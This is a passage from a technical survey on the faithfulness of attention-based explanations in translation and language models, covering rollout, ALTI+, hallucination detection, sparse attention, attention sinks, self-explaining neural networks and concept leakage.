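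A second bias arises because the student receives its hints through attention, so it may find attention-like hints easiest to use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested something close to this by training another Transformer to predict each method's map from a sentence pair. Across the eight methods, the share of top-three source tokens it predicted correctly correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU score. They conclude that the student "benefits from what it can imitate". But a map that is easy to imitate does not necessarily describe the teacher accurately. A faithful map of a messy computation would be hard to imitate, so it would score badly.

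### Necessary words and sufficient words

More direct tests keep the original model and change its input. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the most common are comprehensiveness, which asks whether the prediction suffers without the highlighted words, and sufficiency, which asks whether it survives with only those words. If $r$ stands for the highlighted words and $f$ is the score of the original output, then

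$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A good explanation has a high value on the first measure and a low value on the second. Both also apply to hidden states, as in the toy translation of "Katze schläft", where the score for "cat" was 0.56.

| Highlighted position | Attention weight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katze | 0.3 | 0.62 | −1.44 |
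| end mark | 0.6 | −0.69 | 0.46 |

When only "Katze" is left, all the weight goes to its read-out of 2.0, so the score is higher than with all three positions. "Katze" ranks above the end mark by both measures, although it has half the end mark's weight.

The measures can also conflict. In the film review with both "excellent" and "superb", an explanation that highlights only "excellent" is fully sufficient but has a comprehensiveness of zero, because "superb" is enough by itself. The reverse can happen with a classifier that responds only to the phrase "not bad". If an explanation highlights only "not", its comprehensiveness is as high as possible because deleting that word removes the prediction, but it is not sufficient because "not" alone doesn't produce the prediction. Using only one measure therefore means choosing whether "important" means necessary or sufficient.

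Translation complicates the comparison because the target prefix stays fixed while the source changes. When "gentlemen" follows "ladies and", every source word may count as sufficient and none as necessary. An explanation that covers only the source can't be correct for such a word, yet it would get a perfect sufficiency score.

### Strange inputs or a different model

Removing words from an input makes the input strange, which is a problem when removal is used to explain a model's output. Bastings and Filippova point out that this is equally a problem when removal is used to test other explanations.

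The hidden-state maps for speech are an extreme case. On average, 70% of the encoder's output was zeros each time the decoder ran. Under the attention formula, a hidden state of zeros has a key of zeros and so an attention score of 0, which still gives it some weight. The decoder was therefore giving weight to blank positions that never occur in normal use. If it responds erratically to them, the maps partly measure that response, and some of the disagreement between attention and hidden-state importance may be due to noise in the maps.

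One remedy is to train a model on incomplete inputs. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Jierui Li and colleagues, 2020) does this. For each output token, an explanation method picks the few words it ranks highest, and a surrogate model learns to predict the token from those words alone. The better the surrogate predicts, the better the explanation. This tests sufficiency without giving the model unfamiliar inputs, since the surrogate is trained only on short lists of words. Because the surrogate receives words rather than a pattern of weights, the design doesn't obviously favour attention-like maps.

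However, the surrogate is a different model from the translator. If it can predict "cat" from "Katze", then "Katze" contains the information needed to predict "cat", but the translator may have got "cat" from somewhere else. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with borrowed weights had the same limitation, as does any method that retrains a model on reduced inputs. Researchers can either test the model they want to explain on inputs it was never trained for, or test a different model on inputs that suit it. Madsen and colleagues recommend training the translator itself on incomplete sentences from the start, which avoids this choice but only helps with models trained that way.

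None of these tests compares an explanation with a known right answer. Papi and colleagues say that a human or "gold" reference for their speech models is unattainable, and they call SPES a "silver" one. People can match sounds to words, but they can't tell which sounds a network with 878 million parameters relied on. Right answers are known for artificial tasks that have one correct source token for each output token. In one such task, the sequence reversal of Pruthi and colleagues, ordinary attention put 94% of its weight on the correct token. That is much better agreement than in any of the comparisons with attribution methods, but reversing a sequence requires no context, whereas a translation model needs context for almost every word.

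## Can the weights be turned into more faithful scores?

A Transformer's encoder uses self-attention to mix context into each hidden state, so the state doesn't represent only the word at its position. The self-attention weights partly record which words went into each hidden state, and some researchers use them to trace each importance weight back to the source words. Others have changed the model so that less tracing is needed, or have trained a second model to interpret the importance weights.

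### Multiplying weights through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call this kind of tracing attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer $l$ to get one matrix $W_l$, whose rows show how much each position draws on every position in the layer below. Each layer also adds its result to the existing vector, so they mix in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping its own content. Then they multiply the layers together:

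$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads "Katze schläft" without an end mark. In layer 1, both positions put 0.8 of their weight on "Katze" and 0.2 on "schläft". In layer 2, both put 0.4 on "Katze" and 0.6 on "schläft". These invented weights give

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

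The top row describes the final hidden state at "Katze". The layer 2 weights alone would attribute 0.7 of it to "Katze" and 0.3 to "schläft", but rollout attributes 0.75 to "Katze". Of that, 0.63 stayed at the position of "Katze" in both layers (0.7 × 0.9), and 0.12 moved to the position of "schläft" in layer 1 and back in layer 2 (0.3 × 0.4).

A second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities, so a path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, up to 1.0 can flow from "Katze" and 0.4 from "schläft". Flow is much slower to compute, and its values don't have to sum to one.

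Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much this affected the prediction, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention.

| Rank correlation with removal | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
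|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout is a big improvement on raw weights. But the raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, do almost as well without any multiplication. The last-layer gain was also smaller when the scores were compared with input gradients (0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw weights). On a small pretrained model that classifies film reviews, no method scored above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other relevance methods.

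Rollout makes two assumptions that earlier evidence contradicts. It treats a weight as a share of content, regardless of the value vector's length, and it always attributes exactly half of each new vector to the residual path. Mondal and Jagtap report that, for image models, rollout often gives noisy maps that look the same whichever object the model is classifying. They attribute this partly to rollout ignoring the residual path, although the formula does include that path at a fixed weight of one half.

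Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as post hoc, although it needs only a few matrix multiplications and doesn't require running the model again. Kadem and Zheng classify even reading raw attention weights as post-hoc explanation.

### Measured contributions instead of weights

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, replace both assumptions with measurements. Their method, ALTI+, extends an encoder-only method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) to translation models. It starts from the fact that the vector leaving an attention block is a sum:

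$$\tilde x_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon$$

The term $T_i(x_j)$ is everything that position $j$ adds, after the weights, the value vectors, all the heads and the normalisation step. The term for position $i$ itself also includes the residual path, and $\epsilon$ collects constants. ALTI+ then measures how close each term comes to the whole:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert \tilde x_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde x_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert \tilde x_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde x_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

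where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The output has a length of 6 by this measure, and the three terms are at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from it. The numerators are therefore 5, 2 and 0, and the shares are 0.71, 0.29 and 0.

A term close to zero also gets almost no share, so an end mark with a large weight but a short value vector gets almost none. But the method records the third term in the example as contributing nothing, even though it lowered the output.

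ALTI+ multiplies these shares through the encoder as rollout multiplies weights. In the decoder, the output of each cross-attention block contains terms from the source and a residual vector from the target prefix. The method measures the residual's share and divides it among the tokens of the prefix according to their self-attention contributions. If $P_l$ holds the prefix shares in decoder layer $l$ and $S_l$ the shares of the source words, already traced back through the encoder, the relevance of the source builds up as

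$$R_l = P_l\,R_{l-1} + S_l$$

Information from a source word can reach layer $l$ directly through cross-attention, or indirectly through prefix positions that received it at lower layers. For each predicted token, the shares of all source and prefix tokens add up to one.

By this measure, the word at the same position contributed 41% of a final hidden state in a six-layer German-to-English model and over 47% in a larger multilingual model. Brunner and colleagues had found a median of 10.7%, but they studied BERT, a different kind of model, and used a different measure, based on gradients.

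Using contributions instead of raw weights lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 38.8% in the layer that aligned best. Setting just the raw weights on the end mark and final full stop to zero lowered it to 39.3%, so most of the gain may come from filtering out those two tokens. In almost every layer, the weight on the end mark also correlated strongly with the contribution of the residual path. This supports the claim that weight on the end mark lets the prefix dominate, for which the 2021 study had only suggestive evidence.

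ALTI+ is limited in explaining word choices because it leaves out the decoder's feed-forward layers and stops before the softmax over the vocabulary. Candidate words such as "cat" and "dog" therefore still share one set of scores. ALTI+ is also post-hoc by Danilevsky and colleagues' definition, though it uses only numbers from the original run.

### Finding translations that have lost their source

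The split between source and prefix can help detect hallucinations, such as when a model translates a remark about the view from a hotel window as praise for the staff. If a translation has nothing to do with the source, the source should have contributed little to it. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used ALTI+ to compute the source's total share for each output token, averaged it over the translation, and flagged translations with low averages.

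The evaluation used 3,415 German-to-English translations that other researchers had selected as likely to be faulty. Professional annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations, some fully detached from the source and others only partly. The table shows the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Precision at 90% recall | Fully detached | All hallucinations |
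|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability for its translation | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| Sentence similarity from a separate model (LaBSE) | 70.3 | 25.9 |

At detecting fully detached translations, the source share did more than twice as well as the model's own probability and nearly as well as an external model. At detecting hallucinations in general, it did little better than flagging every translation, which would give a precision of about 9.5%. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over all tokens hides the problem when only part of a translation is invented.

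They also used the score to repair translations, generating several alternatives for each sentence and keeping the one with the highest source share. Human annotators checked 200 sentences and found that this cut the hallucination rate by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. A quality-estimation model trained for the purpose did no better on hallucinations, though it left fewer other errors. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) introduced another detector, built from token contributions, that beat strong classifiers on English-Chinese and German-English data.

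This is better evidence of faithfulness than good alignments, because the annotators judged the translations without seeing the scores. But it validates only the total score for the source, and only in extreme cases. A method could get that total right and still divide it wrongly among the source words.

### Fewer weights

Another approach is to change the model. A softmax gives every position some weight, so a heat map of a long text can contain hundreds of small numbers. Sparsemax replaces the softmax with the row of non-negative numbers summing to one that lies closest to the scores $z$:

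$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\,\lVert p - z\rVert^2$$

For the toy scores of 1.10, 0 and 1.79, the softmax gave weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, while sparsemax gives 0.155, 0 and 0.845. The hidden state at "schläft" now has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the sum.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* whether this certainty extends to the words. They trained recurrent and Transformer classifiers on film reviews and news topics and used gradients to measure how much each word influenced each hidden state. On a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention changed them little. Narrowing attention to a few hidden states therefore doesn't narrow the explanation to a few words.

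On the full film reviews, the weights also agreed less with the words' importance as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suspect that the encoder responds to sparse attention by spreading information differently across the hidden states. Some of the decline may come from their statistic, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. If only two of ten words have any weight, the other eight are tied, and τ cannot exceed about 0.61 against a ranking without ties.

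They also state that word importance becomes more spread out as attention gets sparser, but they report negative correlations, which would mean the opposite. The safer conclusion is that importance remained widely spread at every level of sparsity.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, got more encouraging results by making self-attention sparse throughout trained language models, where it restricts the mixing itself. They add a gate $A_{ij}$, either 0 or 1, to every connection between two tokens:

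$$\text{SparseAttn}(Q,K,V) = \left[A \odot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss also rose slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29.

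Draye and colleagues judged interpretability by the size of circuits, the sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the remaining heads showed a pattern already known from copying, in which each token attends to an earlier one at a fixed distance.

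This does not refute Meister and colleagues, because Draye and colleagues did not compare the weights with the importance of input words. Fewer connections leave fewer paths for a method such as rollout to follow, so the two remedies might work well together. The sparse weights come with each prediction, so the model is still self-explaining in the broad sense. But like the faithfulness objective of Moradi and colleagues, the method explains a retrained model, not the one people were using before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's drawback.

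### Hidden states that differ, or that stay close to their words

If weights mislead because of what the hidden states contain, the obvious remedy is to change the encoder. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) aims to make the hidden states of a text more diverse. If the states are nearly identical, so are their read-outs, and the weights can change freely without changing the prediction. More varied states make the output depend on how the weight is distributed.

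Diversity alone doesn't connect a state to its word. An encoder could produce very different vectors for "waste" and "was" and still store the evidence from "waste" at the position of "was". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address this by tying hidden states to their own words. The simplest version of the idea would add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_j \lVert h_j - x_j \rVert^2$$

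Here $h_j$ is the hidden state and $x_j$ is the word's vector. With a very large $\lambda$, the encoder would stop mixing context, so the weight on each position would apply to a single word. That might be acceptable for sorting reviews, but translation requires context to determine whether "Schlange" means a snake or a queue. A weaker constraint might require only that the word be recoverable from its hidden state. BERT nearly satisfies this already. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of the tokens from its last layer, even though most of each vector's sensitivity was to other words.

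With both changes, the model still produces the weights as it makes its prediction, so the explanation stays built in. But neither change includes the read-out in the weight, so a large weight can still belong to a word that counts against the output.

### Learning what the weights mean

Instead of averaging the weights of many heads, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn from data how to combine them. They fit a coefficient for each head so that the weights predict what happens when part of a language model's context is removed. In its simplest form, the score for position $j$ would be

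$$\text{score}_j = \sum_h \theta_h\,\alpha_j^h$$

where $\theta_h$ is the coefficient for head $h$. In the earlier example with two heads, "Katze" had weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and read-outs of 0.1 and 4.0. Coefficients of 0.1 and 4.0 would give its correct contribution of 0.49. A fitted coefficient can thus stand in for the typical read-out of a head, but it is the same for every input, while real read-outs vary from word to word.

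The coefficients are fitted to the model's behaviour under removal, so the scores are faithful to the extent that removal is a good definition of importance. They are also affected by removal's problem with unfamiliar inputs. The removals require a lot of computation, but they are run only once, to fit the coefficients. After that, each explanation requires only the attention weights. The scores are still post-hoc, because they depend on experiments outside the prediction and on a second, though very small, model.

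Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also trains a model on attention patterns, but with a different target. The model, a small neural network called ExpNet, estimates the probability that each token in a text is important. Its inputs for each token are the 24 attention weights between that token and BERT's classification token, in both directions, for the 12 heads of the last layer.

ExpNet's training targets are rationales, the words that annotators marked as justifying a label. People marked the hate speech texts. For film reviews and grammatical errors, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the three tasks at a time, tested it on the third, and measured its agreement with the human rationales by F1 (higher is better).

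| F1 against human rationales | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on all three tasks, but on grammatical errors every existing method did worse than random choice. More importantly, the scores measure plausibility. Neither the training loss nor the test checks whether BERT's prediction depends on the marked words. Mihaila accepts this and argues that agreement with people is the more principled measure for high-stakes uses, because tests that remove words create unnatural inputs and have no known right answer.

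Despite those problems, rationales aren't a substitute. A classifier labelled the biographies "physician" or "surgeon" partly based on gender, but someone asked to justify the label would mark medical terms, not pronouns. A reader trained on such rationales would learn to highlight the medical terms, and an auditor would miss the bias. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so its training included no mistakes to explain. ExpNet is a post-hoc method, and unlike the fitting of coefficients to removals, its training doesn't reward faithfulness.

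### Attention sinks

Another problem with raw weights is that many heads in current language models put much of their weight on an attention sink, often the first token, which has little to do with the prediction. The end mark has a similar role in the translation models that Ferrando and colleagues studied. This likely happens because softmax weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to add, and weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output.

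An attention sink makes an uninformative token look important in a heat map and makes the differences among the other tokens hard to see. If the first token has a weight of 0.95, a word with 0.04 may be contributing four times as much as a word with 0.01, but both look negligible. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights makes those differences visible again, but it hides how little the head added overall.

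Rollout makes the distortion worse. Suppose every later token in a decoder-only model puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector is zero. At each layer, rollout credits 0.45 of each new vector to the first token, leaving 0.55 for everything else. After six layers, the share left for everything else is 0.55^6, or about 3%, so rollout attributes about 97% of the final vector to a token that added nothing. A related bias would occur even without sinks. Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones, so the first tokens receive attention from more positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for it before applying either of their methods.

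ALTI+ handles attention sinks much better because it measures what a token adds, so a token with a value vector near zero gets a share near zero whatever its weight. The gates of Draye and colleagues remove the need for a sink, since they act after the softmax and the remaining weights don't have to sum to one. In their version of GPT-2, a token has on average far fewer than one open connection per head, so most heads usually retrieve nothing. Coefficients fitted to removals can reduce the score of a head that mostly attends to the sink. But they apply to the whole head, so they also reduce the score of any important word it occasionally retrieves.

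## Can a network be built so that its weights are the contributions?

Most of these repairs leave the output formula unchanged, so a feature that counts against the output can still have a large weight. A designer can instead start by making the output a sum in which each term is one weight times one feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) built such a network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They named it SENN, for self-explaining neural network, and the strict sense of "self-explaining" comes from this model. A year earlier, they had published SOCRAT, a method for explaining translation models without looking inside them.

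### From linear regression to SENN

Their starting point is linear regression:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can understand such a model. The inputs are measurements, each coefficient has a size and a sign, and the terms are added together. If a risk score rises by 0.5 points for each year of age, a 40-year-old gets 20 points from age, whatever the other inputs are.

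They then make the model more flexible by using a deep network to compute the coefficients from the input, which gives $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$. Without further limits, this is about as powerful as any deep network and just as hard to interpret. For example, in the invented film review with both "excellent" and "superb", the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all produce the review's score of 1, so the formula alone doesn't determine how much credit each word gets.

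The next change replaces the raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means little to anyone, so a second network turns the image into a few numbers $h_i(x)$, each of which should measure how strongly some recognisable feature is present:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

SENN therefore has a concept encoder that computes $h$, a relevance network that computes $\theta$, and an aggregator $g$ that combines their products, usually by summing them. For digit recognition, the relevance network produces ten weights per concept, one for each digit.

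Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model self-explaining if it has this form and meets five conditions:

- P1: The aggregator is monotone and completely additively separable, so each product enters the output through a term of its own.
- P2: Raising any product $\theta_i h_i$ never lowers the output.
- P3: Near any input, the weights $\theta$ change by at most a constant times the change in the concepts $h$.
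- P4: Each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of the input.
- P5: The number of concepts, $k$, is small.

In symbols, P3 requires that for every input $x_0$ there are a distance $\delta > 0$ and a constant $L$ such that

$$\lVert x - x_0\rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

The choice of aggregator ensures P1 and P2, P3 has to be achieved through training, and the designer has to judge P4 and P5 for each task.

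### Making the weights behave like slopes

If the weights really were constants, the chain rule would give the slope of the output with respect to the input as $\theta^\top J_h(x)$, where $J_h$ holds the slope of every concept with respect to every input number. SENN's weights aren't constant, so training penalises the difference between the actual slope and this one:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

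The training loss adds $\lambda$ times this penalty to the ordinary classification loss. When the penalty is close to zero, $\theta_i$ is roughly the rate at which the output would rise if concept $i$ rose a little.

If the concepts were the raw inputs and the penalty were exactly zero, each product $\theta_i x_i$ would equal gradient times input. In SENN, these products must also add up to the output, which the post-hoc method does not require.

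The weights can't always meet this requirement. In the review with both words, a small change in either input doesn't affect the score, so the slopes are zero and the weights should be zero too. But the weights have to add up to 1 to give the right score. If the scores stay the same, the penalty is smallest when each word gets 0.5, which seems fair. If the model also has a constant term, however, the constant can be 1 and both weights 0, and the explanation then credits neither word.

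### What removal removes

Setting a concept's weight $\theta_i$ to zero removes the concept. If the aggregator is a sum, the score changes by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, because the other terms are already computed and stay the same. Suppose three concepts contribute 0.60, −0.10 and 0.06, as the positions did in the toy translation. Removing the last one lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.50. In the attention model, deleting the end mark instead raised the score to 1.25, because the softmax redistributed its weight to the other positions.

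Removing a feature's term from the sum also doesn't require an unusual input, such as an image with a grey patch or a sentence with missing words. But the relevance network has still processed the whole input, so the feature may have influenced the weights of the other concepts, and those effects remain.

### Faithfulness, stability and accuracy

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features one at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these falls with the relevance scores. They compared SENN with LIME and with SHAP, another post-hoc method that perturbs inputs, on several small public datasets. They also tested SENN with learned concepts on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report that SENN did better on their measures.

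This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If removal means setting $\theta_i$ to zero, the score falls by $\theta_i h_i$ by definition, which largely guarantees a good correlation with $\theta_i$. The test confirms that the score is a sum of these terms, but it can't detect an influence that passes through the relevance network.

The stability test searches the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the explanation changes most, relative to the change in the concepts:

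$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert}$$

SENN was consistently much more stable than the post-hoc methods. In one example, adding noise to a digit changed an ordinary network's prediction by at most 0.0001, yet the post-hoc heat maps changed visibly. But stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable. SENN was also trained to keep its weights stable, whereas the other methods were not optimised for stability.

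Accuracy fell only slightly. On MNIST, SENN classified 99.11% of the test digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. The difference looks larger when counted in mistakes, which rose from 89 to 130 per 10,000 digits. On the COMPAS data, SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. A mild penalty sometimes improved accuracy, probably because it kept the network from fitting noise.

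These tasks are easy compared with translation. None of the experiments used running text, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left language and speech to future work.

### Attention against the five conditions

Ji and colleagues treat attention and SENN as two ways of constraining the same weighted sum. Applying P1–P5 to a translation model, with the attention weights as $\theta$ and the hidden states as $h$, shows how different the constraints are.

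| Condition | Attention in a translation model |
|---|---|
| P1: separate terms that add up | True of the context vector, false of the output |
| P2: a larger term never lowers the output | Fails, since later layers can reverse the effect |
| P3: weights change only as fast as the features | Fails when the target prefix changes |
| P4: interpretable features | Fails |
| P5: few features | Depends on the length of the source |

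P1 and P2 hold for the simplest attention model, which has one head and a linear read-out, if the read-outs are used as the features. The target prefix and the non-linear layers of a real decoder break both conditions.

P3 fails because the prefix is part of the input at every step. A small change to the vector of a prefix token changes the query, and therefore the attention weights, without changing any hidden state. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero and the left-hand side isn't, so no constant $L$ can satisfy it. With the prefix fixed, attention technically satisfies P3, because the model computes the weights smoothly from the hidden states and $L$ may be as large as necessary. But P3 is meant to make each weight act as a slope, and attention weights don't, because changing a hidden state also redistributes the weights.

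P4 fails because hidden states have no names and mix context. Attention does tolerably well on P5 for a short sentence, but a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 400 weights per head, or 19,200 in a Transformer with 48 cross-attention heads.

A translation model's weights therefore fail four of the five conditions outright. The conditions don't require weights to be non-negative or to sum to one, the properties that make attention weights look like shares of importance.

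### What is a learned concept?

SENN meets P4 only if its concepts mean something to people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the concepts should preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have an obvious meaning. To preserve information, they train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the concepts. To reduce overlap, they train the network to keep most concepts inactive on any one input. To make the meaning clear, they only display the training examples that activate each concept most.

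A reader has to guess what those examples have in common. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves write that one digit concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", which are common in sevens. Another responds mainly to stylised twos. On photographs, the concepts mostly picked out dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. They were still informative in one case, where SENN classified a deer as a ship and the explanation suggested that a blue background had caused the error.

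Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found a more serious problem. P3 limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts, but nothing limits how fast the concepts change relative to the input. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that moved its concepts close to those of a different digit without changing the prediction. One altered image of a nine still looked like a nine, and the SENN still classified it as a nine, but its concept values resembled those of a two.

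Across the test set, the altered images were often closer in concept space to an image of another digit than ordinary images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The relevance weights hardly changed. By the 2018 measure, this counts as excellent stability, because the measure divides by the change in concepts, so a bigger change lowers the ratio.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are distances to learned prototypes of digits. Its weights are constants, so its instability by the 2018 measure is zero. But they altered an image of a two so that its nearest prototype was a zero, while the network still predicted two.

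These attacks are a problem for SENN because stability was one of its main selling points. Someone debugging a model on normal data could reasonably discount them, since the images are artificial and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to similar attacks. Zheng and colleagues propose either training the concept encoder on such attacks or adding a condition that ties $h$ to the input as P3 ties $\theta$ to $h$.

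### Hidden information

A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, where people label the concepts in advance and the network predicts its output from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that these models often encode extra information about the input in their concepts because it improves accuracy, and that the more they do so, the harder their reasoning is to understand.

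*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model must tell odd digits from even ones with only two concepts active. Suppose the concepts were "is it a 3?" and "is it a 4?". If the answers were only yes or no, every other digit would get two noes, and the model could only guess. But concept values are usually decimals. A reader would take both 0.03 and 0.001 to mean "no", while the next layer can learn to treat them differently. The explanation would then mention threes and fours, but the prediction would depend on other features of the digit's shape.

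Making the concepts uncorrelated doesn't solve this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a single concept dimension can still encode several concepts, and recommends minimising the information that dimensions share and having experts help define the concepts. SENN seems especially prone to this problem because its few concepts must hold enough detail for the decoder to redraw the image, and diagonal strokes alone wouldn't be enough.

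A fixed list of concepts will miss things the task needs, which is a reason to tolerate some leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for doing so. Leakage can make the model more accurate, but it makes the concept labels less reliable as descriptions of what each $h_i$ encodes. The product $\theta_i h_i$ is still exactly what $h_i$ contributed, whatever $h_i$ encodes.

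### SENN without learned concepts

If the inputs already have names, the concept encoder is unnecessary. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) used SENN this way to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The 13 inputs, which included signal strengths and the load on each station, served directly as concepts.

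In simulations with three phones and three stations, SENN earned an average return of 1.805 and an ordinary deep network 1.803, while the best rule of thumb in use earned 1.428. The ordinary network had a slightly higher median return. Performance fell as the stability penalty rose, which fits the trade-off found in 2018. However, Nowosadko and colleagues define their stability measure using the model's output instead of its weights, so this isn't an exact repeat of the original test.

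SENN's explanations, averaged over many decisions, correlated strongly with gradient times input and with the related method DeepLift, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP. The penalty should produce the agreement with gradient times input, so this agreement is more a check that training worked than independent confirmation of the explanations.

Nowosadko and colleagues also point out that the relevance network is itself opaque, a problem that better concepts wouldn't fix. The explanation can show that a station's load had a weight of −0.8 in this decision, but not why the weight was −0.8 rather than −0.2. The defence of SENN is that the weight at least predicts how the output responds to small changes in that input.

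C-SENN (2022) and Q-SENN (2024) are attempts to improve SENN on images. C-SENN trains the concepts to be more distinct from one another, and Q-SENN restricts how concepts connect to classes, which reportedly improved both accuracy and interpretability.

### Choosing words instead of weighting them

For text, one old answer is to make the weights either 0 or 1. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a classifier in which one network selects a few words of the text, the rationale, and another predicts the class from those words. Ji and colleagues write the constraint for this family of models as

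$$\alpha_i \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = K$$

where $K$ is the number of features selected.

A weight of zero now guarantees that the second network never receives the word. Attention gives no such guarantee, because of context mixing. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that a complex network then processes the selected words, so the rationale shows which words the model uses but not how it uses them. If the rationale is "not bad", a reader can't tell from it how the two words combined, or even whether they counted for or against the film.

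The guarantee also covers only the second network. The first network reads the whole text, so its choice of words can itself pass on information. It might select a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one, and the second network could learn this code. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when it is wrong, passes on information in the same way.

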